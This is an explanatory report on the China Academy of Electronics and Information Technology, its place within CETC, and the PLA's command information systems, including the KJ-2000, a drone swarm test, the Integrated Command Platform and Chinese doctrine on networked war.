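# The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology and Chinese Military Command Systems

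## What is CAEIT, and what are command information systems?

The China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology (CAEIT) is a research institute in Beijing that designs large electronic systems, chiefly for the Chinese armed forces. It belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned group whose institutes build radars, radios and command equipment for the People's Liberation Army (PLA). CAEIT is the group's overall design institute, which means it sets the architecture of a large system and fits together parts that other institutes and companies make.

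Most of this work is secret. Chinese publications often credit a system to CETC as a whole or mention only the PLA as its user. Several CETC institutes do overlapping work, so information about CETC or the PLA does not by itself establish CAEIT's role.

### From a radar echo to an order

C4ISR is the usual English name for the systems a military force uses to see, decide and give orders. It stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance.

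Suppose a coastal radar detects a ship. The radar sends out pulses and receives an echo, which a device called an extractor turns into a digital report of the ship's position and the time. After a few sweeps of the antenna, there are enough reports to calculate the ship's course and speed. A communications link carries the reports to a control centre, where software compares them with reports from other sources, such as a second radar or a patrol aircraft, and merges those that describe the same ship. This process, called fusion, is difficult. If two radars report positions a kilometre apart, the software or an operator must decide whether there are two ships or only one and a measuring error. A wrong decision can put a nonexistent ship on the map or leave a real one off it.

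The merged picture appears on a map display. A commander asks the staff whose ship it is and what it may do next, then decides whether to keep watching, send a patrol boat, or alert a missile battery. An order goes out over the network. The patrol boat sails and reports what it finds, while the radar keeps tracking the ship. The commander can use the new reports to judge whether the order worked.

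In this case, surveillance is the continuous radar monitoring of the area, while reconnaissance would be a flight to look at this particular ship. Intelligence is the judgement, based on all the reports, of what the ship is. Command is the authority to decide, and control is directing the patrol boat afterwards. Every step uses communications and computers.

Two overlapping Chinese terms differ in whether they include sensors. A command information system is the software, networks and terminals that commanders and staffs use to direct forces. A coastal radar is not part of it, although the system is of little use without the radar's reports. An integrated electronic information system (综合电子信息系统) also includes sensors, and its designers plan from the start for the sensors, communications and command equipment to work together.

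The ship example is close to a real product. A brochure from the 28th Research Institute (1996), now part of CETC, shows a coastal-defence system with the same elements: a radar, communications equipment and a control centre. A US Air Force intelligence centre translated the brochure in 1996. The institute listed thirteen functions for its army command systems, including intelligence processing, message handling, command and control, and "auxiliary decisions", which is almost certainly the translator's wording for decision support. The other equipment in the brochure gives an idea of the technical level. One radar extractor could work automatically, semi-automatically or by hand. Operators could plot flight paths in washable ink on an electronic tablet 80 centimetres square, with a map laid over it. A device that gathered data from many lines accepted at most 4,800 bits, or about 600 characters,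 per second on each line.

A single coastal system is the easy case because one supplier can build all of it. The PLA has four services, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Rocket Force, which operates most of its land-based missiles. It also has four specialised arms, including the Information Support Force, created in 2024, which manages shared networks. Since 2016, five regional theatre commands have directed operations using units from all the services, while the services train and equip those units. In a joint operation, several services fight under one commander. A Navy aircraft might find a ship, an Army radar might track it, and a Rocket Force battery might have the only weapon in range. If each service has bought its own command system, with its own message formats and encryption, someone has to retype reports to pass them from one service to another. In 2003 the PLA began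 its Integrated Command Platform, shared software for commanders, to get the services to exchange data.

### Tong Zhipeng and the business of integration

CAEIT is older than both that programme and CETC, which dates from 2002. The most detailed account of CAEIT's beginnings is a tribute to Tong Zhipeng, the engineer who became its head in 1987. Guo Naichen, who had been Tong's secretary at the institute, wrote it when Tong was 90, so in about 2014. According to Guo, CAEIT was founded in 1984 under the Ministry of Electronics Industry, with the personal attention of the minister, Jiang Zemin, who later became China's president. Its tasks were to study national electronics strategy and to carry out the overall development of key projects.

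Tong had spent his career on equipment. After earning a doctorate at the University of Wisconsin in 1950, he returned to China and developed a portable radio for Chinese troops in the Korean War. Factories sent more than 8,000 of them straight to the front. He later led work on airborne radar and on relay sets for microwave links. According to Guo, when Tong's team ran a new relay set as a complete system, it began to click after some time, and for weeks nobody could tell whether the fault lay in a component or in the system. The cause was a semiconductor part that became unstable as it warmed up. Systems integrators routinely deal with faults like this, which appear only when everything runs together.

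When Tong took over CAEIT, he decided that it would focus on "integration" (集成). Guo presents this partly as a matter of survival, because integration suited the direction of reform in the defence industry and gave the young institute a footing and room to grow. Tong led work to build a Chinese research network that followed the Open Systems Interconnection standards, a set of international standards for connecting computers from different manufacturers. Guo also credits him with first using the term "integrated electronic information system" in China, and with pushing through the early research, top-level design and approval of subsystems under that heading. After 2000, Tong turned to stratospheric airships and to information grids, which are networks meant to provide data and computing as shared services.

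The dates are plausible, since CAEIT claimed "more than 30 years" of history in a recruitment notice for 2017, which fits a founding in 1984. The claim that Tong used the term first is weaker because it comes from a subordinate's birthday tribute. The institute also calls him the pioneer and founder of the field, but that is praise from the same source. Who coined the phrase matters less than the fact that CAEIT made connecting systems its business early on, which is consistent with its later account of itself.

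### What an overall design institute does

That account is the recruitment notice, which the institute issued under its full Chinese name, 中国电子科技集团公司电子科学研究院. The institute described itself as CETC's overall research institute, with more than a thousand staff. It claimed results in three fields: strategy for information technology, integrated electronic information systems, and electronics for aircraft such as the KJ-2000, which carries a large early-warning radar. It also claimed more than 60 science prizes at national, defence or provincial level.

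The profile is about a decade old, and parts of it are out of date. The institute listed three members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering on its staff: Tong, the early-warning aircraft designer Wang Xiaomo, and Wu Manqing, a specialist in digital array radar. Wu became CETC's general manager in 2018, according to Caixin Global's *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China's Elite Engineering Academy* (2026). His name disappeared from the academy's official roster in March 2026, which *PLA Watch #18* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reports under the heading of purges in the defence industry.

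The vacancies in the recruitment notice are more informative than the prizes. CAEIT wanted 66 new PhDs and 35 graduates with master's degrees. The largest group, 13 doctoral posts, was for people who knew how to gather, process and use intelligence, or how to design large software systems and measure their effectiveness. Another ten posts were for systems engineering and architecture design, with a preference for candidates who had analysed the requirements of large information systems. One post was for a specialist in military maps and situation displays for commanders. Others involved satellite constellations, the coordination of unmanned vehicles and the running of wide-area networks. Two of the fourteen doctoral job descriptions mentioned artificial intelligence, each time as one item in a list of skills.

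These are the skills of an organisation that specifies and assembles systems. An overall design institute breaks the user's needs down into functions, assigns the functions to subsystems and defines the interfaces between the subsystems. Other organisations build the subsystems. The institute then assembles them and tests whether the whole system does what the user asked for.

The earlier ship example shows why a command system needs an overall designer. At 30 knots, the ship covers about 15 metres every second. If the commander needs to know its position to within 500 metres, the whole process from radar echo to screen can take little more than half a minute, and less once the radar's own error is subtracted from the 500 metres. The radar maker, the network supplier and the software company could each deliver a good product, yet their combined delays could still exceed that limit. The overall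 designer divides the available time among them and writes each share into a specification.

CETC itself holds such a role for the PLA's data links, the radio networks that pass tracks and orders between aircraft, ships and weapons in fixed formats. Huanqiu's air-show report *中国电科推出军民用网信体系,突出整体解决方案输出能力* describes CETC as the overall technical unit for integrated data links across the whole PLA. This is a good example of what an overall role means, but it is not evidence that CAEIT carries out this one.

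### CAEIT among CETC's institutes

The group's structure makes such attributions difficult. Luce (2012), in *A Model Company*, counted 55 semi-autonomous research institutes in CETC. They were older than the group, most had kept to their earlier lines of research, and they often traded under other names. In a 2024 admissions notice from Southeast University in Nanjing, CETC gave the number of its national-level institutes as 47.

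Three of these institutes matter most for comparison with CAEIT. The 14th Institute works on radar. Its best-known engineer, Ben De, received China's highest science award in July 2026, as China Electronics News (2026) reported. Ben has worked on phased-array radar since the 1960s, according to China Daily's *Radar expert's contributions laid basis for nation's defense systems* (2026). A phased array steers its beam by adjusting the signals of many small antenna elements, without turning the whole antenna. The 15th Institute works on computing and, as Luce notes, calls itself the North China Research Institute of Computing Technology. The 28th Institute is the command-systems institute from the coastal-defence brochure.

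Real projects may not divide as neatly as an idealised version of the ship example, in which the 14th would supply the radar, the 15th the computers and the 28th the control centre, while CAEIT would decide how the three fit together. The 28th Research Institute subtitled its own brochure "Large-Scale Electronic Systems Engineering" and advertised tools for simulating and modelling large systems, which it used in military and civilian design. It was therefore doing overall design for command systems long before CETC existed. When a Chinese text credits "CETC" with a command system, the 28th is at least as natural a guess as CAEIT, and the words "overall design" are not enough to identify which institute is meant.

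### Export controls

CAEIT is on the US Entity List separately from its sister institutes. The list names foreign organisations to which exporters may send American goods and technology only under special licence requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added CAEIT with effect from 12 July 2021. The entry is for "China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology", with the aliases CAEIT and CETC CAEIT. Its address, 11 Shuangyuan Road in Beijing's Shijingshan district, matches the one in the recruitment notice, so this is the same institute. A second entry covers the United Kingdom. *China Academy of Electronics and Information Technology*, a page in OpenSanctions' database of such lists, gives an office address for it in the City of London.

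The Bureau of Industry and Security placed CAEIT among fourteen organisations that it held to be implicated in repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. This stated reason is unrelated to command systems. Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters, in *U.S. adds 14 Chinese companies, to economic black list over Xinjiang*, that Beijing denies the alleged abuses. The American committee that decides on listings needs only "reasonable cause to believe", a much lower standard than proof in court, and the published rule does not specify what CAEIT supplied. The institute had at least been recruiting in a related field, since five of its doctoral posts for 2017 were open to graduates in public safety, urban governance and emergency response, among other subjects. The recruitment notice does not mention Xinjiang.

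The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Adds 34 Entities to the Entity List* also lists, in the same package, five other organisations that directly supported Chinese military programmes in lasers and C4ISR. CAEIT, which specialises in C4ISR, was not one of them. The Bureau set stricter licensing terms for Suzhou Keda, a company in the Xinjiang group, because of its additional relationship with military end-users. It applied the rest of that group's terms to CAEIT, refusing licences by default but reviewing a few categories case by case, such as goods for detecting and treating infectious disease. This does not show that American officials thought CAEIT did no military work, but they did not base the listing on such work, so the entry is poor evidence for anything the institute has done for the PLA.

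The Bureau of Industry and Security added CETC's 14th institute to the Entity List in August 2018, for actions contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. It added the 28th in December 2022 with its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List*. OpenSanctions shows that CAEIT is also on the Canadian government's list of Named Research Organizations, which covers universities and institutes with connections to military, national defence or state security bodies that could pose a risk to Canada's national security. Canada's grounds for listing CAEIT are closer to the institute's main business.

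## Which command systems did CAEIT build, and which did others build?

The best-documented military system linked to CAEIT is the KJ-2000, a large jet transport that carries a radar and a crew of operators who direct other aircraft. CAEIT shares credit for it with hundreds of other organisations. CAEIT's connection to other well-known systems varies, as it announced one drone test itself, while a military institute led a major command programme.

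### The KJ-2000

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so a ground radar cannot detect a low-flying aircraft beyond the horizon. *Chinese Airborne C4ISR* (Wood and Cliff, 2020) therefore puts the effective range of surface radars at about 30 kilometres. A bomber flying low at 900 kilometres an hour covers that distance in two minutes. For a radar at 9,000 metres, the horizon is almost 400 kilometres away, and the warning time rises to about 25 minutes.

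But a radar looking down also receives echoes from the ground. China's first radar aircraft, the KJ-1, failed partly because of these echoes. Its radar could pick out aircraft only over flat land or at high altitude, and China cancelled the project in 1979. Modern radars can separate a moving aircraft from the ground behind it because the aircraft's motion shifts the frequency of the echo.

The KJ-2000 carries its radar in a fixed disc above the fuselage. The disc holds three phased arrays, each covering 120 degrees, so the radar covers every direction without rotating. Wood and Cliff report that it can detect targets at about 470 kilometres and track up to about 100 aircraft at once. Ultra-high-frequency and shortwave radios and a satellite link connect the crew with fighters and ground forces.

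Those links let the aircraft serve as a command post. Operators on board watch the tracks, decide which fighter should meet which target, and radio a course to the pilot. The KJ-2000 can guide fighters to enemy aircraft far beyond the fighters' own detection range, according to SHINE's *The secret history of China's early warning aircraft*. TWZ's *China’s Massive Fleet Of Radar Planes And The Strategy Behind It* treats this work, called battle management, as being as much a part of a radar plane's job as detection. The PLA Air Force took some time to use its radar aircraft this way. Wood and Cliff describe how the aircraft went from providing ad hoc support to being central to operations, as "airborne radar stations" became "airborne command centers".

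Wang Xiaomo, an academician on CAEIT's staff, first tried to obtain such an aircraft with foreign help. In 1994 China began working with Israel on a radar aircraft called the Phalcon, with Wang as chief designer on the Chinese side. The deal collapsed under American pressure in 2000 or 2001. *电磁筑基，预警长空* (Jia, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how Wang had quietly set up a parallel Chinese team, so that a domestic design was ready by then. The KJ-2000 first flew in November 2003.

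Wang became general consultant on the KJ-2000 and recommended Lu Jun, who was 38, as chief designer, although some people thought Lu too junior. Janes' *More indications that Y-20 AEW&C variant is in pipeline for PLAAF* also names Lu as the KJ-2000's chief designer. Wang had pushed for the unusual arrangement of two chief designers, one from the electronics side and one from the aircraft side, which gave the electronics a central place in the project. He also advised the younger designers on the overall technical scheme, systems integration and test flights, according to a 2013 profile in Huanqiu. Wang was chief designer of the prototype for a later export aircraft.

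CAEIT's main link to the KJ-2000 is Wang. Jia and colleagues list him as CAEIT's executive vice-president when it belonged to the Ministry of Information Industry, and later as its honorary president under CETC. China created that ministry in 1998 and CETC in 2002, so Wang was probably helping to run CAEIT when the Israeli deal fell through. CAEIT is therefore a strong candidate for overall designer of the KJ-2000's electronics, but a project record would be better evidence. Wang had earlier run CETC's 38th Institute, and Jia and colleagues do not say which institute employed Lu at the time. The radar came from the 14th Institute.

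The KJ-2000 won the special class of China's National Science and Technology Progress Award in 2010. CAEIT's recruitment notice lists a special-class award but not what it was for. The two may well be the same, although CETC won three more of these awards between 2011 and 2015, according to 环球网's *空警500装备平台国产化 雷达性能跃升远超现役*.

The same report credits the 38th Institute with the radar on the newer and smaller KJ-500, and describes that radar as the aircraft's core mission system. 南昌航空大学's *空警-500*, a Chinese university's web page, mentions CAEIT only as the former name of CETC, which is wrong. That leaves very little evidence that CAEIT had a role in the KJ-500.

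### The drone swarm of 2020

CAEIT is linked more directly to a weapons test in September 2020. A six-wheeled truck with 48 launch tubes fired loitering munitions, small drones that circle over an area until they receive a target and then dive into it. Helicopters released others. TWZ's *China Conducts Test Of Massive Suicide Drone Swarm Launched From A Box* describes footage of up to 11 drones flying in formation while one person directed them from a tablet. The drones' cameras then closed in on mock targets. The setup was a small command system, with sensors, links, a display and a person giving orders.

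TWZ wrote only that CAEIT "reportedly" carried out the test. Army Recognition traces the claim to a statement by the institute, which a defence magazine in Xi'an had picked up. South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of ‘suicide drones’ launched from a truck and helicopters* names the developer only as a CETC research institute, and Tate (2020), writing for Janes, credits CETC with releasing the footage. These reports don't contradict the institute's statement, but they don't independently confirm it, because the press relied on material that CETC and CAEIT had released.

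The statement also fits CAEIT's record. In June 2017 CETC flew a swarm of nearly 120 small fixed-wing drones, and CAEIT flew 200 that autumn.

CAEIT's contribution in 2020, apart from running the test, is less clear. The drones looked like the CH-901, made by another Chinese company, Poly Defense. That model is about 1.2 metres long and has a combat radius of 15 kilometres. CAEIT may therefore have supplied the launcher and coordination software for another company's drones, which would be normal for an integrator.

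Some of the publicity went beyond what the footage showed. According to a report quoted by Army Recognition, the system could launch 200 drones at once, which would take five such trucks. The Xi'an magazine expected the swarm to enter service soon, while TWZ thought it was unclear whether the PLA had it in service. A more refined truck launcher from a different company, COEG, later appeared at a Chinese arms fair, according to TWZ's *Drone Swarm Launcher Truck Displayed At China’s Big Arms Expo*.

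### Job descriptions and exhibition stands

CAEIT's 2016 job descriptions cover much more than these two projects. They show what the institute was working on or wanted to work on, but they do not name any system it delivered.

CAEIT sought a map specialist with skills in electronic sea charts, two- and three-dimensional military maps, and the symbols that staff officers draw on them. The post also listed separate displays for the command situation, the intelligence situation and the battlefield environment. For satellite work, CAEIT accepted experience with network protocols that store data until a link becomes available. The posts for unmanned systems covered boats and submarines as well as drones. Software developers on the network-management team needed to know the standard tools for monitoring traffic and faults.

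CAEIT also advertised for a mechanical designer, preferably with experience of laying out wiring in CATIA, a design program that aircraft makers use widely. Another vacancy was for someone to plan maintenance, train personnel and produce electronic manuals for equipment under development. An institute that only drew up architectures would be unlikely to need either of them, so CAEIT's work probably extended to installing equipment and supporting it in use.

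CETC's public displays cover similar subjects without crediting CAEIT. At an air show in autumn 2021, the group exhibited demonstration systems in seven fields, including joint intelligence processing, command and control across all domains, and data links. In October 2021, Huanqiu reported that there were separate data links for coordinating weapons, commanding units, training pilots and controlling drones. The centrepiece was an export version of a modular system for detecting and shooting down drones. The report attributes everything to CETC as a group and presents the displays partly as export goods. The displays show what CETC was offering customers, and the PLA may use different systems.

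There is even less evidence about who built an earlier regional system, often called "Qu Dian". StrategyPage's *Chinese Blue Force Tracker Tested* (2007) describes it as a satellite-based command system that let commanders see what everyone else on the network was doing. Chinese troops were testing it in September 2007, a few months after China launched a military communications satellite to support it. The report is short, cites no documents and does not name a builder, so it gives no reason to credit CAEIT or any other institute.

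### The Integrated Command Platform

The 61st Research Institute of the General Staff Department, then the PLA's central staff, was the overall designer of the PLA's best-known shared command system, the Integrated Command Platform, not CAEIT. *Enabling Information-Based System of System Operations* (Pollpeter, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) reports that the institute began the work in 2003 and needed six years. The institute also supervised the other participants and dealt with faults after delivery.

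Earlier command software had disappointed mainly because developers did not know what users needed, and users did not understand joint operations well enough to tell them. The 61st set up a Requirements Assessment Center and worked through more than 1,000 military requirements documents before development started. Military experts proposed each requirement, technical experts built something to meet it, and test units tried out the result. In all, 8,000 people from more than 300 military units, research institutes and companies took part.

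The chief designer, Wang Jianxin, split the work into a common foundation and separate applications. The 61st built the foundation, and each service developed its own software on top of it. A missile brigade and a fighter base need different planning tools, for example, but both must be able to read the same report of a ship's position. Splitting the work this way kept the 61st's task manageable and helped win over the services, which kept control of their own applications.

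To limit cost and risk, the 61st adapted existing software wherever it could. Chinese guidance on such projects recommended that 80 percent of the software already be mature, but the actual share in the platform is unknown. The existing network security software that the 61st first chose did not meet the required standards, so the institute wrote its own.

Among the industrial partners, Pollpeter and colleagues single out CETC's 15th Institute, which probably had a major role. They do not name CAEIT. There were more than 300 participants, so CAEIT quite possibly made a minor contribution, but it is unlikely to have been the overall designer.

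The military kept that job partly because its industrial partners resisted an all-Chinese platform, which they believed would need substantial foreign technology. The deputy commander of the Nanjing Military Region, which had helped to define the requirements, also said that the local electronics industry could not understand what the military wanted. This is the military's side of the disagreement, and it may be unfair to the companies.

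Logistics units said the platform had little automation and not enough specialised software. Other users found it poor at collecting, searching and analysing information, and old databases were difficult to merge with the new one. Supporting equipment was also a problem, since a shortage of field radios and backup lines made it hard to command on the move. But the Shenyang Military Region reported results in 26 areas, including coordination between air and ground forces. Pollpeter and colleagues judged the programme a success overall, while acknowledging that little information about its performance was public.

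The Indian defence magazine Force is more enthusiastic about the "Integrated C4I Complex", apparently the same system under another name, which reached the PLA's ground forces in 2010. According to Force, it unified hundreds of separate systems. In most combined-arms brigades, every vehicle now shares one map showing the others' position, ammunition, fuel and current orders. The network can switch to simpler and stronger signals, down to Morse code, if an enemy jams it, and each fighting vehicle carries signal flags as a last resort.

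The praise and the complaints can both be accurate, because sharing a map among the vehicles of one brigade is much easier than passing a target from a Navy aircraft to a Rocket Force battery.

The platform's name is also easily confused with that of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a separate system used for policing in Xinjiang. The history of the military platform does not show who built the police one.

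### How well joint command works

Shared software lets the services exchange data, but their officers still have to act on it together. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) concludes that the PLA will probably have difficulty with joint operations in a major war. The study, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, draws partly on interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and other places who had dealt directly with the PLA. It looks for weaknesses, to balance a literature that mostly describes Chinese strengths. The interviewees had seen the PLA from the outside, so they could say more about how its ships and aircraft behave than about what happens in its command posts.

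Jones and colleagues credit the standing joint commands with real progress and see the remaining obstacles mostly in habits and institutions. They expect the pairing of a military commander with a political commissar in each Chinese unit to slow decisions in combat and sometimes cause disagreement.

They also doubt that the PLA is good at dynamic targeting, which means finding and attacking targets that nobody planned for and then checking the result. Such targets leave a command system very little time. *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026) reports that the study also found the PLA Air Force to be far better at hitting stationary targets than moving ones. Exercises do not always help, since many are scripted or too easy.

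The purges of senior officers have made matters worse. In January 2026 China removed Liu Zhenli, the head of the Joint Staff Department, and Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to the Strategic Studies Institute's *2026 Carlisle Conference on the PLA* (2026). *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) predicts that the purge will make it harder for the theatre commands to lead large joint operations but will barely affect front-line units' ability to fight.

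SWP's *The Transformation of the Chinese People’s Liberation Army into a ‘World-class Military’* (2025), a German study, had already noted that PLA doctrine conflicts with Xi Jinping's concentration of decisions at the top. The doctrine calls for mission command, in which a superior sets the goal and subordinates work out how to reach it. SWP does not expect the PLA to master joint operations until a new generation of commanders takes over.

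According to Ma, the CSIS study found that the purges had left weaker commanders in place, who show less initiative and depend more on decisions from above. Such officers need a working connection to headquarters more than independent-minded ones do. Jones and colleagues recommend that in wartime the United States and its partners attack the PLA's networks, partly to create uncertainty and friction between its levels of command.

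## How are networked forces supposed to gain an advantage?

Lu Jun, the chief designer of the KJ-2000, argued in January 2017 that networks can change the way combat power grows. His essay appeared in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, and Huanqiu reprinted it as *空警2000总师:中美都处在信息化战争的起跑线上*. Lu signed it as CETC's chief scientist. He had helped to run CAEIT as a vice-president from 2005 to 2013, but he did not write on its behalf.

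### Lu Jun's three kinds of war

Lu complains that people call a war informatized as soon as the armies in it have information systems. He borrows an image from Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, of a warrior who receives a rifle and swings it like a sword. Lu focuses instead on how a force combines its people, weapons and organisation, and divides modern war into three kinds on that basis.

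In single-platform mechanised war, each ship, tank or aircraft fights mainly with its own weapons, and its electronics serve only that platform. A force's combat power is the sum of its platforms' power, so two similar ships have about twice as much as one.

In mechanised war supported by information systems, a network connects sensors to missiles so that the force can see farther, react faster and shoot more accurately. Jamming plays a supporting role by weakening the enemy's information systems, which pushes the enemy back to fighting platform by platform. Lu calls the network a multiplier of combat power, but he still counts this as mechanised war because the electronics are there to help missiles hit their targets.

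Informatized war proper needs three strike systems to work together, using missile, electromagnetic and information weapons. Lu mentions means such as jammers, lasers, high-power microwaves and hacking. He writes that combat power grows exponentially at this stage.

Lu classifies recent wars by this scheme. He puts the Gulf War of 1991 in the single-platform category, although it is often treated as the first high-technology war. American forces used many precision weapons, but people, lasers or the missiles' own terrain-matching equipment guided them, and the services mostly acted separately on plans made beforehand. In Lu's view, the American move towards networked war only began in 1991 and was complete by the invasion of Iraq in 2003. He thought NATO showed the same advantage over Libya in 2011. None of the three wars was informatized in his sense, but he saw signs of that kind of war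 in the F-35 fighter and in American ideas about fighting in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum.

Huanqiu's headline puts China and the United States at the same starting line. Lu himself wrote of "developed countries" and made a narrower claim, that nobody has achieved a breakthrough in the basic theory behind military information systems. He relies on a classification of the sciences by Qian Xuesen, the founder of China's missile programme, which separates basic theory from engineering. In Lu's view, the Americans are experimenting at the engineering level, which is why they produce so many concepts and no unified system. He concludes that China should not copy the design of American equipment.

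This is a weak argument for equality. By Lu's own account, the United States had already mastered the second kind of war and was moving towards the third, while China still had to make the first leap, from separate platforms to a networked missile force. The Americans had built such a force by 2003 despite the lack of basic theory.

Four years later Lu was more confident. At a seminar reported in Global Times' *Future AWACS to include multiple platforms* (2021), he said that war was about a system rather than an individual aircraft, and that platforms in space, in the air, on the ground, at sea and under water should work together. He also said that China's radar aircraft were two generations ahead of American ones. He counted the KJ-2000 as one generation ahead because of its phased-array radar, and the KJ-500 as a generation beyond that. This comparison of individual aircraft is a poor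 guide to how well either side's network works.

### Counting sensors and launchers

Lu gives no formula for his three kinds of growth and does not define what is growing. An invented example gives a rough test. A force has three missile launchers and three radars, and a radar and a launcher count as one pairing if the radar can send target data to the launcher.

| Situation | Pairings | Usable launchers |
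|---|---|---|
| Each launcher uses only its own radar | 3 | 3 |
| The same, after losing one radar | 2 | 2 |
| All radars share with all launchers | 9 | 3 |
| The same, after losing one radar | 6 | 3 |
| Network lost, launchers have their own radars | 3 | 3 |
| Network lost, launchers have no radars of their own | 0 | 0 |

With full sharing, the number of pairings is the number of radars times the number of launchers. Adding a fourth radar and a fourth launcher would raise it from 9 to 16, and adding a fifth of each would raise it to 25. This growth is fast but not exponential, because exponential growth multiplies the total by the same factor at each step, and here the factor falls from 1.78 to 1.56 and keeps falling.

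With nine pairings, the force can still fire only three missiles if each launcher holds one. Networking lets it choose the best-placed launcher, even if that launcher's own radar cannot detect the target, as long as the target is in range and the data arrive in time.

Multiplication therefore fits Lu's second kind of war quite well, but the exponential claim for the third kind is harder to defend. If jamming doubled the number of missiles that got through and hacking doubled it again, the growth would be exponential, but it would soon stop because Lu has only three strike systems. He also gives no evidence that each system would multiply the effect of the others, so "exponential" is probably best read as "much more".

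One weakness of counting pairings is that it treats every radar report as equally useful. The 28th Research Institute, CETC's command-systems specialist, has tried to correct this. In *A framework of force of information influence and application for C4KISR system*, Mao, Diao and colleagues (2024) modelled how strongly information from one part of a command system affects another, from sensing through intelligence processing and decision-making to firing. (The K in C4KISR stands for "kill".) One of the nine engineers who wrote the paper also lists a PLA unit in Nanjing as an affiliation.

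Their model uses information entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For equally likely possibilities, entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number. If a ship is equally likely to be in any of eight squares on a chart, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A radar report that narrows this to two squares leaves 1 bit, so the report provided 2 bits of information. Adding a second radar creates three more pairings in the example above, but if it reports the same two squares, it provides no new information about the ship's position.

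Mao and colleagues tested their model in a simulated air battle and concluded that it could measure what each flow of information contributes to a task, though simulating one scenario cannot show how much a real network would help. They propose using the model to design a command system's architecture and rearrange it during use. This is close to the work of an overall design institute, although here the 28th did it rather than CAEIT.

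*The PLA's Use of Multi-Domain Mesh Networks*, a report by the consultancy Exovera, cites a military expert who said on Chinese state television in June 2025 that a Type 055 destroyer and a KJ-600 radar aircraft had shared targets in real time. The expert also said that aircraft and drones could help a YJ-21 missile hit a target 1,500 kilometres away. The destroyer's own radar cannot detect a ship at that range, so it would depend on other platforms to find the target. A high-flying radar aircraft can detect ships only about 400 kilometres away, so it would have to fly some 1,100 kilometres ahead of the destroyer. Otherwise, a satellite or drone would have to find the target.

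Timing is also difficult. At an average of two kilometres per second, the missile would take more than twelve minutes to arrive, and a ship at 30 knots would move over 11 kilometres in that time. The missile would need fresh data on the way or have to search for the ship itself. Exovera gives no test results for the claim. If the firing ship's links to other sensors failed, the long-range shot would be in the last row of the table.

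### Systems confrontation

In the example, the networked force loses three of its nine pairings if one radar is destroyed, but at least six if the network is cut. PLA writers have built a theory of victory around this sort of difference. According to *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a study for the American research organisation RAND, they see modern war as a contest between two "operational systems" more than between armies or individual weapons. They call this systems confrontation (体系对抗). In this theory, a side wins by paralysing the other's operational system, so that the enemy loses the will and ability to resist.

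Engstrom finds that most Chinese texts divide an operational system into five parts: command, firepower, reconnaissance and intelligence, information confrontation (which attacks and protects information), and support. The texts also recommend four kinds of target. In the example of the coastal radar and missile battery from the start of this report, an attacker could jam the link that carries radar reports, interrupting the flow of information. It could disable an essential function, such as the ability to command or to fire. It could attack the structure that joins the control centres and radars into a network. Or it could disrupt the timing, so that reports arrive too late to be used for aiming.

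The PLA would assemble most of an operational system only when it expected to fight, and would tailor it to the campaign, such as a blockade or a defence against air raids. Some parts exist in peacetime, including reconnaissance and some of the command organisation. Common data formats matter a great deal because units may have to connect quickly to others they rarely work with.

Engstrom warns that many of the capabilities in these texts were aspirational. The PLA had not yet fielded some components, and its theorists were still arguing over how to use them. The study, now eight years old, is good evidence of what PLA writers wanted, but doctrine alone cannot show that the PLA can achieve this under attack.

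*Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) describes how the PLA came to see dependence on networks as a vulnerability and invested in cyber and electronic warfare to exploit it in others. The PLA has to expect similar attacks on its own networks. It communicates through an extensive underground network of fibre-optic cables, with satellites and short-wave radio as additional routes.

Extra routes help only if they fail for different reasons. If two links each fail one time in ten, and the failures are unrelated, both fail together only one time in a hundred. A jammer that covers both links, or a bomb on the building where they meet, removes most of that benefit. Fibre is hard to jam, and Exovera estimates that the PLA bought 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) of it in 2024. But moving ships and aircraft can't stay connected to a cable, so many sensors and launchers need wireless links, using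 radio or light, even where fibre connects the headquarters.

### The network information system-of-systems

The PLA calls the shared network meant to connect its forces the network information system-of-systems (网络信息体系). Official English translations usually shorten this to "network information system", which obscures the distinction between two common Chinese words for "system". Engstrom explains that a *xitong* can be a component of a *tixi*, a larger whole that combines several types of system and performs many functions. The PLA's term uses *tixi*, so a radio network or a piece of command software is only one part of what it covers.

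The idea of a network information system-of-systems grew out of decades of trouble with separate systems. Kania traces PLA command automation to a trial that Premier Zhou Enlai approved in 1973 for the missile force. The Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, extended the effort to the rest of the PLA in 1978. The resulting systems were fragmented, and in the early 2000s the PLA turned to common standards and the Integrated Command Platform. The network information system-of-systems is supposed to connect sensors and weapons as well.

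The wording changed under Xi Jinping. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, reports that the PLA had been pursuing a "system of systems" capability based on information systems. At the Communist Party congress in October 2017, Xi called for joint operations based on network information systems and for the ability to operate in all domains.

In April 2024 the PLA created the Information Support Force to take charge of its network. Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman, called the force a key support for coordinating how the PLA builds and uses the network. At the same time, China abolished the Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and information work since the end of 2015. Its space and cyber branches became separate forces, and all three forces now answer directly to the Central Military Commission.

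*情報支援部隊の創設に伴う中国人民解放軍の組織改編*, a NIDS commentary (Sugiura 2024), notes that the PLA has not fully explained the reorganisation. Nobody outside the PLA seems to know whether the new force absorbed the Joint Staff Department's information and communications bureau. The bureau descends from the department that, according to Kania, oversaw the Integrated Command Platform, so if it stayed in the Joint Staff Department, two organisations may share responsibility for the PLA's networks and command software.

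In December 2024 Xi inspected the Information Support Force and called for "leapfrog development" of the network, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses building strong, modernized information support force* (2024). This suggests that he considers the network unfinished.

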